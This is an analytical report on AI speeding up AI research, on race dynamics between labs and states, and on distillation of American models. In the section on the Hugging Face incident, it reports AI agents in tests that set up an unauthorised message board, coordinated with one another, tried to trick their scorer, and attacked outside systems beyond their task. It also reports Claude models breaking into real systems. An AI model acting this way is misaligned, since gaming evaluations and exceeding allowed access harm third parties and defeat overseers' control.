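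People still make much of the decisions about what to do. High-level planning makes up a minimal share of the work OpenAI's agents produce. In the six months before OpenAI's report, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention.

None of these figures shows how much faster the models are improving. Labour is only one input to research, so making staff twice as productive doesn't double the rate of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if staff worked about five times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would take productivity gains about ten times as large as those it saw. Redwood Research interprets this as roughly a fortyfold speed-up, which it considers far too high. Because these estimates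 differ so much, a survey of how productive employees feel can't show how much faster progress has become.

The best direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, on which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

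METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The doubling is uncertain. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The 1.4 figure might mean that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models and so exaggerated the later growth. It might also mean that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Fist and Khan note that Epoch AI's own index showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

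Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic let it use its models for free. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors may like the idea of a company whose product improves itself.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its share filing, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's findings show Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted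 evidence.

### When AI might take over the research

METR's estimate had a large effect on forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November 10 forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that the estimate implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before the update, the group member with the earliest forecast had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

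The group used several methods, which disagree by more than a year.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
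| Extrapolation of how much faster staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date depends most on METR's figure. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026. Such an unexpected measurement is a reason to doubt the forecasting model, which Lifland and colleagues checked for faults, but the measurement may also be too high. When they added an estimate that AI had sped up progress only 1.2-fold in May, the full model's dates moved later.

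The same group's forecasts have moved a lot in the past year. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, the scenario the group had published the year before. By November, the group thought acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of that scenario. The two assessments measure different things, but they suggested opposite conclusions about whether the scenario was too fast.

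Other forecasts are generally later. Extrapolating from recent trends, Chan and colleagues estimate that AI will be able to carry out research projects lasting several months by mid-2028, close to OpenAI's target date. Fist and Khan cite a simple METR forecast that AI will automate over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. A leader that plans to reach automation first and then pause could therefore have anywhere from months to several years to prepare for that decision.

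### Would an explosion make a lead permanent?

Sytsma's RAND model is the most detailed attempt to answer this, at least for economic power. Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, and counted how often the leader's income per person became 100 times the follower's. This happened in 39% to 62% of runs, depending on how long the initial head start was and how fast investment responded. Of those runs, 96% included an explosion-like feedback in which a gap in AI quality widened by itself.

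These percentages don't measure the probability that a lead becomes permanent. Sytsma varied $p$, the rate at which the quality gap closes by itself, evenly from −0.5 to 0.3 a year. Negative values mean an explosion, so this choice of range built an explosion into about 62% of the runs. The simulations show that an explosion usually produces an extreme gap if it happens and persists, but not how likely an explosion is.

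The strength of the feedback also depends on how much progress is assumed to leak to the follower. Sytsma got the value of 0.5 by starting from software progress of 1.4 a year (a doubling every six months) and assuming that automation makes it four times as fast, which adds 4.2. Half of this counts towards the quality of the technology, and the follower fails to copy a quarter of that half. The result is 0.53, which Sytsma rounded down. The feedback would be about 0.1 if the follower failed to copy only a twentieth, and zero if it copied everything.

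Sytsma's model also keeps the feedback constant for the full 20 years, and the leader never hits a limit. In the example with the two developers, the leader did hit one, and the follower caught up six months later, however far behind it had fallen. Sytsma acknowledges that if the follower caught up faster the further behind it was, his model would produce a very large but finite gap instead of one that grows forever.

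A longer head start only modestly increases the chance of a large lead. With fast-moving investment, extending the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of runs with a hundredfold gap from 46% to 62%. The economies converged in roughly a fifth of runs, regardless of the length of the head start.

If an explosion occurs, the follower has to react early. Sytsma simulated a follower that waited until the leader was five times as rich and then tried to restrict the leader's research and hardware growth. Even a strong version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of the cases with an explosion, compared with 93% of those without one. The median time to a hundredfold gap in the explosion cases was about ten years, according to Sytsma's newsletter summary, and the fastest took three. An economic advantage would therefore take far longer to build than the software explosion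 itself.

The leader's own products may let the follower catch up before then. If a leading company's model designs a better one, which designs a third, a rival that can use the third model can have it design the fourth without repeating the research behind the earlier ones. A leader that kept releasing its best model could never get far ahead, because each release would bring the follower almost level.

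The leader can respond by keeping its best model for itself. Developers already appear to do this for weeks to months before a release, according to Fist and Khan, and the delay matters more as progress speeds up. In the example with the two developers, a three-month-old model is 11% less capable than the newest one at month 0 and 75% less capable at month 23. A follower using the leader's public models would therefore get steadily less help from them, even if the delay stayed the same.

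A leader could also sell its best model but limit how much each customer uses. This could keep rivals from using the model to automate their own research, which takes a lot of computing. The 10% of OpenAI's researchers who use AI most each use more than $7,000 worth a day. A rival that bought that much for each of 1,000 researchers would spend more than $7 million a day, which the seller would probably notice.

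Holding back the best model costs the leader revenue it needs to buy the chips that keep it ahead. Because several American companies are close in capability, one that withholds its model may lose customers to another that doesn't. A government could pay a company to keep a model internal, or order all of them to do so. Even then, the model would give the leader a lasting advantage only if nobody stole the weights, because a thief with enough chips could immediately use a stolen copy to help develop the next model.

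## The dangers of racing ahead

A developer that speeds up its research has less time to study each model before a better one replaces it. This is one of the main arguments in *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. A country or company races when its main aim in developing AI is to reach AGI first.

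### Less time at every level

Suppose AI passes through ten levels of ability before it becomes dangerous, and spends six months at each. Safety researchers get 60 months with steadily better models. If developers move twice as fast, each level lasts three months and the researchers get 30. By the time AI reaches any given level, including the dangerous one, they have done half as much work as they would have at the slower pace.

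If racing doubles the pace of AI development, safety researchers get the same models but have half as long to work with each one. This answers a common defence of racing, which is that safety researchers need the most capable models, both to study and to help with the research, so slowing AI down might slow them down too.

To see what the argument assumes, write $v(c)$ for the pace at which developers move through ability level $c$, and $s(c)$ for the safety work that researchers do per month at that level. The safety work they have done by level $C$ is

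$$S(C) = \int_0^C \frac{s(c)}{v(c)}\,dc$$

Doubling $v$ halves $S$ if $s$ stays the same, but $s$ might change too. A developer that doubles its pace by automating research could also use that AI for safety work, and if $s$ doubled as well, $S$ would not change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead expect competition to lower $s$ by drawing people and AI labour away from safety. Some of the necessary work, such as passing laws or negotiating with a rival government, also can't go much faster.

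The argument also gives every month equal weight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) suggests that later months matter far more. On this view, slowing down in 2023 would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, while an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. A developer that agrees might race through the early levels to build a lead, then use it to slow down near the dangerous level.

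The catch-up model gives a rough estimate of that plan's tradeoff. Doubling the leader's pace lengthens the pause it can take at the dangerous level from about 7 months to about 12, but also brings that level 12 months sooner. Racing therefore adds about five months of safety work at the dangerous level and loses twelve months of earlier work. It is worthwhile only if the leader actually pauses and the later months are more than twice as valuable as the earlier ones.

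Racing also reduces the value of existing safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its AI stays below the highest level of ability the developer knows how to handle. Much safety research consists of tests that show when an AI is about to exceed that level. The results are of little use to a developer that feels unable to stop in response.

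Misalignment is only one of five catastrophic risks on their list. The others are deliberate misuse by whoever controls AGI, a preventive war, a series of smaller disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual handover of power to AI systems that each behave as intended. Solving alignment wouldn't remove any of these four. Most of them call for laws, treaties and stronger institutions, and a race leaves less time to put these in place.

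### If the rival races anyway

Holding back may give the lead to someone less careful. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei, who wants to slow down, also thinks that refusing to build AI would leave it to authoritarian powers. This is a strong argument against holding back because most of the dangers would remain if the other side kept racing.

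Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a payoff table to rate how good each outcome is for a country that has to choose between racing and holding back.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Country races, as advocates of racing see it | 4 | 2 |
| Country races, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it | 3 | 1 |

On the advocates' numbers, racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the first country to get AGI may not gain a decisive strategic advantage. They lower the value of both sides racing from 2 to 1, because such a race is so dangerous. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true if "dominant" means always better, but racing is still never worse in this table. It does as well as holding back against a rival that holds back, and better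 against one that races.

Their case therefore also depends on the claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival races with probability $p$ if the country races, and with probability $q$ if the country holds back. The average payoff is then $3-2p$ for racing and $3-3q$ for holding back, so holding back is better if $q$ is less than two thirds of $p$. If the rival is certain to race when the country does, the country's restraint has to bring that probability below two thirds. The payoffs only rank the outcomes, so the threshold is just an illustration, but it shows that a country needs considerable influence over its rival for restraint to be the better choice.

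Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do about a rival that will race no matter what, because they think no such rival exists. In 2025, they pointed out that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between countries, and that many leading models were open-weight. They wouldn't expect any of this in an all-out race. They also acknowledge that a race between two countries could be worse than losing if it carries a high enough risk of human extinction. The 1 in the table would then fall below 0, and a country should hold back even if its rival is certain to race.

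The reply also assumes that the careful developer stays careful while it races.

### A model of a race to the precipice

A simple model shows how competition can erode that care. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of $s$, its project succeeds with probability $s$ and ends in disaster with probability $1-s$.

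A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ measures hostility and ranges from 0, when the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. If they are fully hostile, B gains nothing from A's success, so it is willing to cut its precautions almost to zero, which would bring its score close to 0.8. To stay ahead, A can't choose a safety level above 0.4, so the probability of disaster is 60%.

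Now suppose $e$ is 0.5. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.4. B could win only by choosing a level below 0.4, which would give it less than a 40% chance of success. Letting A win is worth half of 0.8, or 0.4, to B, so B doesn't try to win. The probability of disaster falls to 20%.

In general, the leading team can maintain a safety level equal to its lead in capability divided by $e$, up to a maximum of 1. This partly supports advocates of a lead, since a team with a lead of 1 could be completely safe even against a fully hostile rival. But in this model the lead comes from luck and no team can widen it by working faster, so the model doesn't show that racing to get a lead is safe.

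The table gives the average probability of disaster when $\mu$ is 1.5.

| Teams | Hostility $e$ | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Hostility raises the risk because it makes losing more painful, so teams give up more safety to avoid it. With five teams, the best two are usually closer together, and the leader has less room for precautions. (There is an exception. If capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own, extra teams can make the race safer, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team with no need to gamble.)

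In this model, it is always safest for teams to know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Two hostile teams in that position both choose a safety level of 0.75. If each learns only its own capability, a team with the highest possible capability still chooses 0.75, but every weaker team chooses less. When both capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Public knowledge isn't always worse than private knowledge, though, as the top row shows.

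Hostility in the model depends on what developers believe. Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters", which is close to an $e$ of 1. A government that persuades its developers of this makes them more willing to take risks, whether or not it is true.

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same attitude to risk, so their results don't directly test the worry about a less careful rival. The example with A and B can be adapted to test it. If B would never take precautions, disaster is certain if A withdraws, and A lowers the risk to 60% by competing. But if B skimps on precautions only because it is competing with A, B would choose complete safety once A withdrew, and A raises the risk from zero to 60% by staying in. The case for keeping a careful developer in the lead therefore depends on how much of its rivals' recklessness comes from competition.

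Commercial competition can have a similar effect on release dates. In the model in Qi's *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026), a product gets better and safer the longer a company works on it, but the first company to release gets a larger share of the market. Suppose each year of work closes 63% of the remaining gap to the best possible product, and companies discount future profits at 10% a year. A company without competitors would release after 2.4 years. If two companies compete and the first to release gets 60% of the market, the first release comes after less than nine months. Qi also finds that additional competitors make the rush worse. However, the model assumes that a better product is always safer, which doesn't hold if the danger comes from the AI's capabilities.

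### What developers have done under pressure

Anthropic once committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety measures fell behind the models' capabilities. It dropped the commitment in February 2026, according to Qi. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival laboratories kept going. Because the company gave competition as its reason, the decision is direct evidence that competition affects safety commitments, though it doesn't show that Anthropic then released a model it would otherwise have held back.

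OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 is weaker evidence. After Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved resources from other planned products to speed up the company's response. The episode shows how quickly a company can react to losing its lead, but Qi doesn't report any cut to safety work.

In an earlier case that did concern safety work, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the alignment of superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that OpenAI broke this promise. The company disbanded the team in 2024. Competition for compute is one plausible explanation, but a company without rivals might also have preferred to spend the compute on products.

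Some people inside the companies do blame the race. Axios reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left because he believed Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to build systems that might be impossible to control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with much of this and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, but said the company was trying its best. Their views are informed, but they are opinions about the companies' motives and can't show what either company would have done without the other.

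### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone, through a test of hacking ability. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them instead communicated through a message board they had set up without permission, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

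Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to trick the automated scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined in anyway. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

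The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but the incident didn't affect OpenAI's customer data or products. It matters mainly for what it suggests about more capable agents. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is a guess, and Amodei heads a competing company, though that company's own models have also broken into outside systems. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubted that better security alone would prevent similar incidents. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

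OpenAI traced the agents' behaviour to several causes. Training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, the agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and they adopted goals from one another. The tests also ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. An internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 didn't realise how significant the team's findings were, and testing resumed. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, more than a week after the attack began.

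A company in less of a hurry might have followed up the signs from May, but organisations also miss warnings when they have no competitors. METR's investigation can't settle which explanation is right, because it covered what the agents did and why, but not OpenAI's own investigation process. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, to examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. To find out whether competition played a part, investigators would also need to know how managers set deadlines and what they decided to skip.

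Incidents elsewhere suggest that such failures can happen without commercial haste. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems during hacking tests. An evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. AISI, a government body with no AI products to sell, also reported unsanctioned behaviour when it tested Claude Mythos 5. But competing companies had trained all of these models, so a race could still have contributed to the behaviour by affecting their training.

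OpenAI's response also shows that a company can slow down in a close race. It locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its frontier training runs. Then, within a few months of the attack, it released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a major advance. Around the same time, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

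### Why the risk is still low

Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. Their fairly brief review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't remove anything.

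If people are safe because AI systems have limited ability, every advance in ability reduces that protection, and safeguards have to improve fast enough to replace it. This makes the time-at-each-level argument more pressing. It also makes a good safety record so far weaker evidence that developers can safely go faster. The protection may already be shrinking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

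### Three dangers in a race between states

A race between the United States and China would add dangers that a single company can't manage. Rendall and colleagues describe three: the rival might win, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control of the AI.

Racing does not guarantee victory, and it may push a rival that wasn't racing into trying harder. War is also a danger, partly because nobody can count AI capability the way satellites count missiles, so both sides might enter a crisis believing they were stronger. A state that feared its nuclear weapons would soon be useless might also be quicker to use them, or might hand launch decisions to AI to save time.

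Losing control of AI has no equivalent in earlier arms races, because both sides could lose to the weapon itself. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2025 strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which compares the problem to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who think that way might accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control to avoid falling behind.

Having many developers makes this worse even if all of them mean well, because one developer's mistake can endanger everyone. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one. If their errors are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them goes ahead.

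A longer lead makes the rival less likely to win, but it may increase the danger of war by making the rival more desperate. Its effect on the risk of losing control of AI depends on whether the leader uses the extra time to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues criticise Aschenbrenner's plan for a "healthy lead" because it assumes that the US government would treat safety as an important goal. They see little sign of that in the Trump administration's policy of seeking global AI dominance.

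### The danger of winning

A race could also end badly if the winner's AI were aligned and did exactly what its owners wanted, because they may want something harmful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that reducing the risk of losing control of AI can increase the risk that someone uses it to seize power, since AI that is easier to control is more useful for that purpose.

Anthropic's warning about AI and repression in China applies equally to an American president or the head of a company. If AI could replace them, soldiers, officials and employees could no longer stop such a leader by refusing orders. Rendall and colleagues therefore warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home.

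A long lead can itself be dangerous. If a rival is two months behind, the leader has little time to exploit its advantage before someone else can resist it. A two-year lead gives it far more time for safety work, but also far more time to entrench itself. Anyone who wants a long lead for safety's sake therefore needs some other check on the leader, such as courts, legislators or outside auditors with enough access to see what it is doing.

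In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), which Rendall and colleagues draw on, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman combine these points to argue that racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. A state races because it believes superintelligence would let its owner dominate everyone else. But a technology that powerful would also give rivals a reason to attack before it was finished, be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and let whoever controlled it escape democratic limits. These dangers therefore grow as the reason for racing becomes more convincing.

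Rivals may not react as the argument predicts. Rendall and colleagues themselves think it unlikely, though possible, that a nuclear-armed state would start a war over research that looks harmless and that its leaders may dismiss as science fiction.

Other critics question whether superintelligence would be so decisive. The political scientist James Fearon thinks even superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a small lead in AI may give little military advantage, and that a winner might need a much larger one. If they are right, the winner would be less dangerous, but winning would also be worth less, so this objection doesn't help the case for racing.

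Advocates of racing have a better answer when they accept the danger and compare the possible winners. Someone may build superintelligence whatever the United States does, and a country with elections and courts might be less likely to abuse it than one without them. This comparison favours racing only if elections and courts would survive the power that winning brings, and if China would otherwise win.

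### Being ahead speeds up everyone

Anthropic's strategy rests on the hope that a careful company can lead without making the race worse. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which a company shows that safer practices are compatible with commercial success, and others copy them to compete for staff and customers. When researchers join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Those companies then tend to become more interested in the practice.

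But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, admits "a real tension" in the strategy. It works best for the company in front, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Amodei says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, and believes that its record vindicates the strategy overall. Outsiders can't easily check that judgment, because nobody knows how fast the other companies would have moved without Anthropic.

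In the catch-up model, when the leader doubles its pace, its advances keep leaking, so the follower speeds up too and reaches the dangerous level after about 19 months instead of 29. A careful leader that speeds up to stay ahead of a reckless rival could therefore bring that rival to the dangerous level about ten months sooner.

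## Keeping models and methods from rivals

A careful leader's advances help a reckless rival only to the extent that they leak. A company can do a lot to limit leaks by itself, but it needs a government's help against a foreign state.

### Ideas and people

Published research gives a follower an idea and some evidence that it works, but the follower still has to do the engineering, run the experiments and train the model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a small team of academics that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 in about seven months, working from limited public information. AlphaFold 2 is Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins.

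Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. Copying also doesn't remove the need for experiments. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs.

Researchers who join a rival bring unpublished knowledge, probably including which ideas failed. The new employer gets this knowledge immediately but needs chips and data to use it. American companies limit these departures partly by paying well. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

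The leader can also read the follower's papers and hire its staff. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas could make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute.

### Open and stolen weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, rivals get the whole model at once and need only the chips to run it. They can also train it further or use its outputs as training data. They don't get the original data or training methods unless the developer publishes those too.

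*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) points out that much of this leakage runs from China to the United States because the best American models are closed. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the American company Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its coding agent. Another American developer, Thinking Machines, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model.

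Anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards. Anthropic observed in May 2026 that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves, although Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

A follower that steals a closed model's weights and has enough chips can immediately use the leader's best work, possibly before any customer has seen it. Stolen code or training methods take longer to be useful, because the thief still has to train a model, but they also help with later models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies.

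A 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, describes five levels of defence for AI developers. Defences at the first level can probably keep out amateurs, and those at the fifth could probably stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. The AI Futures Project wrote in August 2026 that American companies were "far from" being secure against states, though this was a judgement rather than an audit finding. Outsiders can't easily check that judgement because companies have good reason not to publish their weaknesses.

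### How distillation works

A follower can distil a model through the leader's ordinary products, without breaking into anything. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and in the original technique a "student" model learns to match all of its "teacher's" probabilities. Companies don't show customers enough information for this, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains, so distillers today train on the text that the teacher writes. They typically proceed as follows:

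1. The follower writes prompts that cover the skill it wants.
2. It sends them to the teacher, often through many accounts if the owner forbids this use.
3. It throws out bad answers and keeps the good ones, with the reasoning behind them if it can get it.
4. It trains the student to predict those answers word by word.
5. It improves the student through reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts tasks itself and training strengthens whatever scored well.

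For a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 bilingual examples and used these to train one of Alibaba's models further. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is paying for a difficult answer once and using it repeatedly. The follower also avoids paying experts to write solutions and avoids much of the leader's trial and error.

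Followers can collect a leading model's judgments and reasoning as well as its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade other answers to guide reinforcement learning, and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. The attributions rest largely on Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with all three companies.

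Interconnects considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter much. But Moonshot and MiniMax together might have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The comparable training set for Olmo 3, an open American model, had 20 billion.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower get several times as much out of its compute, but not ten times as much. The evidence is weak, and the saving depends on the skill. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models saved far more compute on a set of mathematics problems than on a set of science questions. Smaller models also learn less from distillation. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

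### Why the follower still needs chips

Reinforcement learning limits how much compute distillation can save. The student model has to learn from its own attempts, not another model's, and generating them takes most of the compute. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert expects distillation to matter less as developers do more of this training. (Lambert also writes Interconnects, so the two pieces are not independent assessments.) Copied examples are most useful when a developer enters a new field, such as advanced physics, and needs a starting point.

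Anthropic accepts that distillation requires a certain amount of compute, and uses this to argue for tighter chip controls. Chip controls and measures against distillation support each other, since a rival with fewer chips can train less on the model outputs it collects.

A follower can get the teacher's answers quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. But turning the answers into a finished product takes much longer, and by then the leader may have a newer model.

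Copying usually helps a follower catch up, but Epoch AI argues that the follower needs its own innovations to pass the leader. Still, a model trained on another model's answers can surpass the original. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and Interconnects attributes much of this to good distillation from versions of Opus. A follower could similarly combine a rival's answers with better training of its own, but copying alone doesn't teach it to train models well. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

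### The September 2026 advisory

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies also disputed the $5.6 million training cost that made DeepSeek famous, because it left out the cost of distilled data.

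The agencies described companies that spread requests over many accounts and resellers and switched routes automatically when an American company blocked one. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls short of accusing Beijing of directing them. Reuters found that, in official documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation in general but doesn't tell companies to distil American models.

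None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis. According to the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. It called the American companies' regional bans unfair and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese developers. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that the foreign ministry credited self-reliance for China's progress.

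Beijing is right that distillation is a common technique, and it is not in itself illegal. But that doesn't answer the charge that companies used fraudulent accounts and broke the terms of service. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American developers themselves face lawsuits from writers, artists and publishers who say the developers trained on their work illegally.

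### How much of China's progress it explains

An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) also thinks that distillation gives reasoning training a useful start but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress.

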